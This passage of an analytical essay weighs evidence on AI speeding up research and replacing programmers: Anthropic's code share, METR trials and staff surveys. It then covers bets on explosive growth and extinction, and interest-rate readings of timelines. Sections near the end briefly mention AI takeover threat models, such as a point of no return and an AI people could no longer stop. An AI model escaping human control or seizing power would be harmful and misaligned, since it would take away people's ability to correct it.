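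AI research may also speed up a lot before the milestone. METR's May review criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility, and if METR's November estimate is right, research at Anthropic has already sped up that much. Lifland and colleagues stress that the 1.7-fold speed-up they attribute to AI is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Labour is only one input to research, so achieving that speed-up through labour alone would take a far larger increase in labour.

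This is evidence against the strictest view of the bottlenecks, that faster coding hardly helps until AI also has good taste. It is weaker evidence about what happens later. METR's estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR saw no sign of a major shortage of ideas, computing power or data over the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

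## Are programmers being replaced? Code, speed and jobs

Nobody can watch a company choose between its engineers and its AI. Other things about programming are measurable now, and people cite all of them as evidence that AI is replacing programmers. They may mean that AI writes most of the code, that programmers work much faster, that companies employ fewer of them, or that a company could manage without any. In autumn 2026 the answer at Anthropic depended on which they meant:

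| What "replacing programmers" could mean | Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all the code | Yes, over 90% by the company's own count |
| Staff work several times as fast | Probably, but estimates range from under 3x to 12x |
| The company employs fewer people | No, its staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024 |
| The company could manage without programmers | Not yet |

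### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The six months ended in September. That autumn, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought the 90% prediction had been wrong, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

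People can read the prediction as covering either Anthropic's code or everyone's. Anthropic's own code reached the predicted level about a year late. Claude's share of the code that the company merged into its products rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company reported over 90% for September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

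Elsewhere the share was much lower. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers save to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. AI's total share must have been higher, because there are other tools and people don't always label AI's work. Still, two people on opposite sides of a bet that AI would write "90% of code" could both have claimed to be winning by citing different figures.

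Even figures for the same company may not measure the same thing. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later the company's official figure was over 80%. AI's share is unlikely to have fallen, so Cherny was either speaking loosely or counting code that the official figure left out. Greenblatt thinks AI writes a larger fraction of single-use scripts than of the code a company keeps, so a count that includes scripts would be higher.

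The prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Infobae adds that Anthropic didn't disclose how much of Claude's code went into use without human corrections. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the figure also advertises its product.

The 90% may not be a simple share of lines. Anthropic also said in the prospectus that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote exactly 90% of that code, each engineer wrote the other 10% by hand, which is over 4.5 times their entire daily output in 2024. That is hard to believe, because engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. For them to be writing less by hand than they did in 2024, AI's share of the lines would have to be above about 98%. So either "more than 90%" is a large understatement or the company is counting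 something other than lines.

AI's share of code can be high even if programmers write as much as before. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 lines a day starts asking AI for another 900 lines a day of charts and test scripts that she would never have bothered with. AI now writes 90% of her code, though she still writes 100 lines herself. Greenblatt calls the share of lines a poor metric for this reason. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, but staff said it was making them only 20–40% faster.

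Amodei's miss is a reason to doubt his timing, including his forecast that AI will be as capable as Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. But Anthropic later passing 90% isn't much evidence for short timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 can also accept that AI types nearly all the code in 2026.

### Trials of how fast programmers work

In the first half of 2025, METR tried to measure directly how AI affects programming speed. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

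The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The experiment was good, but most of the developers were using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now obsolete. Their misjudgment is still relevant because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

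METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February. They worked on more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.2x |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

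Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

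METR notes that these problems affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The bias could still be large if the missing tasks are long ones. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Over all ten tasks, AI makes her about twice as fast. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is 1.04x.

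Measuring how much AI helps programmers gets harder as they depend on it more. METR considered paying participants more, running shorter and more intense experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment would stop them choosing their tasks strategically, but even fewer would agree to take part.

### What Anthropic's staff said

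In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they could produce with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The typical answer was about four times as much. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate their gains.

Greenblatt responded with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, complaining that nobody outside the company could tell what "4x" meant. He lists several possibilities. It could mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as quadrupling the number of staff, which is a much smaller benefit because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. Or it could mean that last week's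 work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last meaning exaggerates the benefit most easily, because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If it took an hour instead of a week, she worked 40 times as fast, but she might never have thought the dashboard was worth a week's work. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much more *value* they were creating with AI, and the answers averaged around 2x.

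Using the strictest meaning, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's figure was about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. He said that if he became convinced the strict figure was 4x, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years. Few measurements that a company could make in a month would change a forecast that much, so the survey's vagueness is frustrating.

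### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to get round self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Between April and June 2026, engineers at Anthropic were typically adding about eight times their 2024 daily amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) asked how large the gain would be if the new code were as useful, line for line, as the old. (He was giving his own view, and others at METR disagree with it.)

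His simplest model treats research as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa shows that an eightfold rise in code implies a similar rise in output whether or not code is much use without more of other work. If code and other work have to go together, researchers with fast AI will move their time out of coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. That frees a lot of time for other work, and output rises 2.75-fold. If code can easily take the place of other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to have made coding only about 5 times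 as fast, and output rises 2.9-fold.

This result holds only when the rise in code is close to eightfold. With the later figure of 45, the same equations give a rise in research of 3.7x if code and other work have to go together, 6.7x in the simplest model and 12x if one easily replaces the other. So the 45-fold rise, though much larger, gives a less precise estimate of how much more research people are doing.

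Some of the extra code may also just be longer code. In METR's first trial, the developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If the figure for Anthropic is about 1.8, the eightfold rise there is really 4.4-fold. A version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up unimportant code the most then gives a researcher uplift of about 2x. Kwa also thinks people write a lot of barely useful code because it is easy and fun. Someone at METR, for example, redid a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate for mid-2026 was around 2.5x.

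### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's autumn report on Anthropic, which led Cotra and the AI Futures Project to shorten their timelines, is less directly about programming. It compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get this acceleration by expanding its training compute more quickly, but the size of the acceleration is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.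 On the other hand, adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models to an index that included only some of its recent ones raised the estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted, which outsiders can't check, had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

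A faster pace of AI progress is not the same as faster staff, but Greenblatt has a rough formula that connects them. He thinks about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from using more computing power in training. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, then:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

Staff who work four times as fast would therefore make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. By the same formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI corresponds to staff working about 3.7 times as fast. The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give answers from 11x down to 2.8x.

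The 12x speedup that staff reported in October came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. It was double the figure from a few months earlier, with a previous model, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these polls little weight because people answered without much thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

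### A schedule to compare with

When Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast in autumn 2025, he thought there was only about a 6% chance of AI as powerful as Amodei described by early 2027. To make the forecast testable, he wrote down how fast research engineers would have to be working at each point if it was going to come true. The estimates since then fit his schedule surprisingly well:

| Date | Speed of engineers on Greenblatt's schedule | What staff reported | More cautious estimates |
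|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.2x to 1.4x | |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | 4x | 1.75x (Greenblatt) |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | about 6x in mid-2026 | 2.5x (Kwa) |
| September 2026 | 5x | 12x in October | 3.7x (from METR's estimate) |

The last two cautious estimates cover all of researchers' work. AI probably helps more with engineering than with the rest, so the speedup for engineers may have matched the schedule throughout. Greenblatt's 1.75x is only a guess, but he gave the schedule a 6% chance. Anyone who shared his doubts in 2025 should now take very short timelines more seriously.

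Amodei's forecast still looks unlikely to come true on time. The schedule also has milestones for what AI can do by itself. By September 2026, AI was supposed to be able to do a junior research engineer's job with a little management. By December, it was supposed to do virtually all research engineering without people. There is much less sign of such autonomy than of the speed-up.

### Doing without programmers

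In October 2026, after months of staff reporting large speed-ups, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, though they saw some signs that AI working entirely by itself would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizing METR's view that AI working alone couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

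People use Claude Code in much the same way outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction.

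However, the knowledge that mattered was knowledge of the subject, not necessarily of programming. People from every major occupation completed coding tasks. A hospital might therefore stop needing programmers before it stopped needing someone who understands patient records, and that person would do some of a programmer's job under another title. The number of programmers would then fall even though AI still needed a human to direct it.

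In January 2026, Amodei made a new forecast that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That window ends in January 2027. METR's evidence from October suggests that AI is very unlikely to do all of it by then, even at his own company, though whether it will do most of it is arguable.

Anthropic has passed the spending milestone that a reader proposed as a replacement for the Automated Coder. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in April 2026 the value of staff use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded what the company spent on staff. This is stricter than the reader's test because it covers all staff, not just engineers, but looser because it leaves out pay in shares. Six months later, AI was still mainly an assistant, so the milestone came well before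 AI could replace the engineers, which is a good reason not to use it as a proxy for that.

### What has happened to jobs

Anthropic has so far added staff as AI has written more of its code. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold over roughly the same period, so revenue per employee rose about 15-fold. Anthropic is a poor guide to other employers, because few companies gain customers that quickly. Its headcount also includes salespeople and lawyers as well as programmers. But its growth shows that a company doesn't have to shrink once AI writes 90% of its code.

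National figures depend on who counts as a programmer. A Washington Post analysis in March 2025 found that the number of Americans employed as "computer programmers" had fallen by 27.5% in two years, while the number of "software developers" had fallen by 0.3%. In US statistics, programmers mostly write code to other people's designs, while developers, of whom there are many times more, also do the designing. Someone who bet on "programmers' jobs" in 2023 could have won easily or lost, depending on which job title the bet specified.

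In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. They found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after the researchers adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole.

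This is what we would expect if AI were doing the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners. For programmers, though, most of the fall came before coding agents were much use. Claude Code launched only in February 2025, and that spring METR found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. AI may have helped beginners more than experts, or companies may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing had become much more expensive.

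In 2025 the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 US job cuts that employers blamed on AI, under 5% of all the cuts it recorded that year. This count relies on the employers' explanations. A company that hired too many people might blame AI to sound modern instead of admitting a mistake, while another might not mention AI to avoid upsetting its staff. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, counts of layoffs will also miss most of its effect, and people who never got hired are harder to count.

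These figures mostly describe 2025, before AI got much better at long programming tasks. When Todd scored forecasts in October 2026, he still judged AI's effect on jobs across the economy to be small.

### Cheaper software and the demand for programmers

Even if AI makes programmers much more productive, companies may not employ fewer of them, because people buy more software when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity of demand is *e*, halving the price multiplies the quantity people buy by 2^*e*.

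Suppose AI halves the programming time that each piece of software needs, and the price falls by half as well. At an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2^1.5 or 2.83 times as much software. Each piece takes half as much work, so the demand for programmers rises by 41%. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy only 1.41 times as much, and the demand for programmers falls by 29%. In general, if AI cuts the work and the price to 1/*k* of what they were:

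new demand for programmers = old demand × *k*^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity | Cost falls by half | Cost falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% fewer programmers | 68% fewer |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 41% more | 216% more |

The same improvement in AI can therefore more than triple the number of programmers or cut it by two-thirds. Someone who looks only at employment can't tell whether AI hardly helps programmers or makes them ten times as productive while demand has an elasticity of 1.

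The calculation counts programmers' time as the only cost of software and leaves out the cost of AI. Suppose a piece of software that used to need $100 of programmers' time now needs $30 of their time and $20 of AI. The price has halved, and at an elasticity of 1.5 people buy 2.83 times as much. But each piece needs only 30% of the old labour, so demand for programmers falls by 15%. As companies spend more on AI and less on people, even very elastic demand stops preventing job losses. Once AI can do all of the work for less than a person costs, programmers can lose their jobs however much software people buy.

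So the number of programmers could rise for years and then fall quickly when AI takes over the last tasks that need a person. Rising employment would therefore not be evidence that AI is far from replacing them. Falling employment isn't strong evidence that AI is close, either, because with an elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall even if AI only assisted programmers.

### The diffusion gap

Jobs can also lag because employers are slow to use what AI can do. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quantifies this delay, which he calls the diffusion gap. It runs from the arrival of AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, until AI is actually doing at least half of them.

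| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |

He leaves out the last figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. For his 10-year median, he started from the history of personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way.

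The gap could be much shorter because AGI could organise its own adoption. Companies that bought computers needed IT departments, security experts and special software, but AGI could meet all of those needs itself and train the staff as well. Alexander's main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, which accounts for almost all of the chance he gives to a gap of more than 10 years. He doesn't think regulation will delay adoption everywhere, because some jobs need no government approval, and success in those would help AI win approval elsewhere. He says regulation has delayed even Waymo, the driverless-car company, by only about five years.

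Suppose a reader offers Alexander a bet that AI will not be doing half of all knowledge work by the end of 2030. To reach half, AI would have to become capable in time and then spread quickly. If the two are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then takes under three years to spread that far is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. AGI arriving in 2028 or 2029 and spreading even faster adds perhaps another percentage point. The two may not be independent, since a very capable AI would be better at arranging its own adoption. At the extreme, if early AGI always spread quickly, the chance would be 25%.

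The reader will probably win, but that won't show that AGI is late. With the simple 6% figure, a missed deadline would lower Alexander's probability that AGI arrived by 2027 only from 25% to 20%, and his probability of a short diffusion gap by the same amount. Both drops are small because the bet tests the two beliefs together, so a loss wouldn't show which one was wrong. If AI does take over half of knowledge work by the deadline, that will be strong evidence for both.

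The same problem affects programming, where the gap ought to be unusually short because programmers tend to like new tools and nobody needs a licence to let AI write code. Even so, when AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, the company's tool accounted for only about one in 25 saved changes on GitHub. A bet on programmers' jobs across the US would partly be a bet on how quickly banks and hospitals copy what AI companies already do.

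A more serious problem with using job losses as a warning is that someone who waits for half of knowledge work to disappear before worrying about AI could be too late. Alexander's median estimate is that it will take four years to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median for the diffusion gap is 10 years, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive, in most cases, while employers are still adopting human-level AI. He gives a 25% chance that within three years of AGI people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and a 50% chance within 10 years, the same odds he gives for the diffusion gap.

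Bettors who disagree about when AI will be able to replace programmers would do better to make two bets, one on AI's ability and one on programmers' employment. They could settle the first by having AI attempt a random sample of real programming jobs from ordinary companies, without help from anyone who can code. The second could be on how many programmers those companies employ three years after AI passes. If AI hasn't passed by an agreed date, both sides get their money back on the second bet.

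## Bets on economic growth and on catastrophe

People care when AI will replace programmers mostly because they want to know whether AI will transform the economy or kill everyone. Some people have bet on those outcomes directly.

### Fifteen per cent in a year

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet against explosive growth on the social network X. Within two days he and another sceptic, Andrew Ho, had agreed terms with three opponents. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on Moll's website, lists three separate pairs:

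| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person (output per person, adjusted for inflation) is at least 15% above its highest level a year or more earlier. The bet uses the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis series *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), which grew by 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 15% growth takes nearly eight years.

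The bettors measure from the previous peak so that recovering from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by 20% and then recovered completely within a year, it would have grown 25% from its low point, but people would be no richer on average than before the recession. The bettors also count only humans in the population. If official statistics ever included AI systems, output per person could fall during a boom.

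At 4:1, both sides break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%, assuming a dollar is worth as much to them in a boom as in ordinary times. The terms adjust the payments for inflation, but people who are already much richer get less out of an extra $100,000. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to Albanie in a boom. The $4 he wins for each $1 staked would then be worth only $2 to him, and he would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. If the same is true of Ho, betting against fast growth is worthwhile for him as long as its chance is below 33%.

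Barnett had tried to solve this problem in two bets in 2023, one with Caplan. Under the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet* (Caplan, 2023), Barnett wins if world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. The stakes are the final value of $2,000 and $500 of American shares bought in July 2023, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial after such a boom. Caplan expects bottlenecks to prevent that growth, mainly political ones such as decade-long waits for building permits.

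Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years with predictions that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. Tabarrok has called a bet a tax on bullshit, but in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) he writes that he doesn't think either side of this bet is bullshitting, and that he would side with Moll.

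### What the growth bet could show, and how late

If growth jumped to 15% a year on 1 January 2030 and stayed there, output wouldn't be 15% above its previous peak until the first quarter of 2031. The official estimate for that quarter would come out around the end of April, so the bet would resolve 16 months after the boom began. With growth of 30% a year, it would resolve after about 10 months. In either case, it would be obvious that something extraordinary was happening before the bet resolved.

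The threshold is also so high that it excludes some enormous changes. If output per person grew by 12% a year from 2028 to 2033, it would nearly double in those six years, but MacAskill's side would still lose.

Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, think growth will accelerate remarkably slowly because of "weak links", the tasks that people still do slowly after machines have taken over most of the others. Suppose AI comes to do half of all work instantly, and people spend all their time on the other half. Output then doubles. If the changeover takes five years, the economy grows by about 17% a year, including its usual 2%, and the fast-growth side wins the bet. If the changeover takes six years with the same technology, growth is 14.5% a year and the fast-growth side loses.

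GDP may also be a poor measure of what AI does for people. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) gives an example in which people consume only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music too. But growth in real GDP is an average across goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. As people spend a larger share of their money on music, growth falls from 5% towards 1%. AI could have a similar effect if it made existing goods almost free and people spent their money on new goods that were still scarce. Trammell thinks self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

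For someone worried about losing control of AI, the greater problem is that a growth bet could resolve too late. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that, years before growth speeds up, people may pass a "point of no return" after which they can do little to reduce the danger. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the money to a political faction that wants to take power. His historical example is European colonialism. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He claims only that growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come, not that the point of no return will definitely come first.

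The growth bet will therefore be stronger evidence about AGI if the fast-growth side wins than if it loses. Suppose an onlooker gives a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2030. She thinks 15% growth by 2033 is 35% likely if AGI arrives by the 2030 deadline and 2% likely if it doesn't. If the fast-growth side wins, her estimate for AGI rises to about 95%. If that side loses, her estimate falls only to 40%, since AGI could easily have arrived without making GDP grow that fast.

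Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that allows for more of these possibilities. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year up to the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, so a long and fairly steady boom would be enough. The bet also counts production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in space for purposes of their own. Because the terms are this flexible, somebody has to judge what counts, and Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan do it.

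### Paying the believer first

An ordinary bet on human extinction is useless to the person who expects it, because she can't collect if she is right. The solution is for the doubter to pay at the start, and for the believer to repay more if everyone is still alive on an agreed date. These are the terms of three such bets, all of which are still open:

| Doubter and believer | Paid at the start | Repayment, before adjusting for inflation | Due | Equivalent interest rate after inflation |
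|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% |
| Bryan Caplan and Greg Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | over 19% |

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out Caplan's bet that the world will not end by 2030. He wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth then, or if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. He considers it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money by 2030 without Yudkowsky.

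The second bet is large enough to matter to the people who made it. Grilo (2024) says in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he made it to raise money for animal welfare. He sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or a charity of his choice €20,000, adjusted for US inflation.

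Grilo expected his investments to return 5% a year, so €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028. He therefore needed a 60% chance of getting the €20,000 to break even. Extinction barely affected his calculation, because he put its probability at one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would mean he never had to repay.

An onlooker who at first finds the two men equally credible should move towards Grilo's view if people are still alive in January 2028. Survival is about twice as probable on Grilo's view as on Colbourn's, so her confidence in Colbourn's view would fall from 50% to 33%. No result could move her towards Colbourn's view, because the catastrophe that would support it would also kill her.

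### Why a believer might prefer a bank

In general, if money earns interest at a rate *r*, and someone puts the chance of doom within *t* years at *p*, she breaks even when:

repayment = payment now × (1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the bet lasts three years. A believer who gives doom a 50% chance and receives 100 now breaks even if she promises to repay about 232. A doubter who gives doom a 2% chance and lends her the 100 breaks even if she promises to repay about 118. Both expect to gain from any repayment between those two figures.

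If a bank will lend to the believer at 10%, she would owe it 133 after three years, and the bank can't collect if the world ends either. She should therefore turn down any bet that requires her to repay more than 133, including one that doubles the doubter's money. The two could still agree on a repayment of, say, 125. But accepting even 133 would show only that she put the chance of doom above 13%, so the bet would reveal much less about her beliefs than the figure of 232 suggests.

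In January 2025, Kokotajlo declined a bet with Grilo, who had offered €10,000 at even odds that superintelligence wouldn't arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo objected that he would be risking money before AGI, when he valued it much more, to win money afterward. Grilo could pay him upfront, but then Kokotajlo could do better with a low-interest loan. Grilo worked through the figures and agreed that Kokotajlo probably could.

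Caplan (2026) isn't persuaded by this kind of answer. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Grilo made a more careful version of the argument in the discussion of his bet with Colbourn. He argued that someone who refuses a good bet because loans are cheaper should take out more loans until the next one is as expensive as the bet, and then take the bet as well.

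Grilo's logic is sound for someone who has a use for unlimited money now, but most people don't. Someone who gives doom a 50% chance also expects a 50% chance of living with the debt, and she may want to spend her last years working to prevent the disaster. Kokotajlo has partly acted on his view. He left his student loans unpaid, bought a car on the longest financing he could get, and made several prepaid bets worth about $1,000 in total. He made the bets to prove he was serious, though he thought they weren't financially rational. The lack of massive borrowing is only weak evidence that people's stated probabilities are too high, because even sincere believers would have good reasons not to borrow that much.

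Some believers can't borrow cheaply. Colbourn had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, though that rate could rise. His bet with Grilo was more expensive, equivalent to borrowing at 21%. He said he bet mainly to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. One reader complained that bets made partly for publicity are a worse guide to what people believe.

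Doubters also have reason to refuse, because they may not get their money back. A believer who expects the world to end has little reason to save enough to repay them. If she sets aside 200 to guarantee repayment of the 100 she received, she has less to spend than before and gains nothing from the bet. A house is better security, since she can live in it until the world ends, but Colbourn had heard that a court might not enforce such a contract. He had offered to bet up to $250,000 for nearly a year before Grilo came along, and only one person had accepted, for about $30. The bettors on US growth have no security either and rely on each other's reputations.

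### Reading timelines from interest rates

If many people expected doom or enormous wealth, they would want to borrow, and banks would stop offering cheap loans. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this idea to try to infer timelines from the bond market, where trillions of dollars are at stake. They argue that people who expect to be much richer or dead have less reason to save, so interest rates would have to rise to attract savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because the prospect of growth may raise them while the prospect of extinction lowers them.

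In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. Halperin repeated the argument in March 2026 in a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within its historical range. He thinks this rules out strong confidence among investors that growth will soon reach something like 30%. He doesn't think interest rates can show whether investors expect growth of 5%.

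A moderate chance of transformation would have little effect on the 30-year interest rate. Suppose an investor would normally accept 2% a year on a 30-year bond, but now thinks there is a 20% chance that by the time it pays out she will be dead, or so rich that the money means nothing to her. The bond is worth 20% less to her, and spread over 30 years, that raises the rate she needs to only about 2.75%. If she put the chance at 50%, she would need 4.4%. Halperin quoted a rate of 2.75%, but many other things affect rates, so this isn't evidence that investors see a 20% chance of either outcome.

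Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines. For a 10-year bond, a 50% chance of death or great wealth within ten years would raise the interest rate an investor needs from 2% to over 9%. If this theory of interest rates is right, investors as a group clearly don't share Kokotajlo's expectations.

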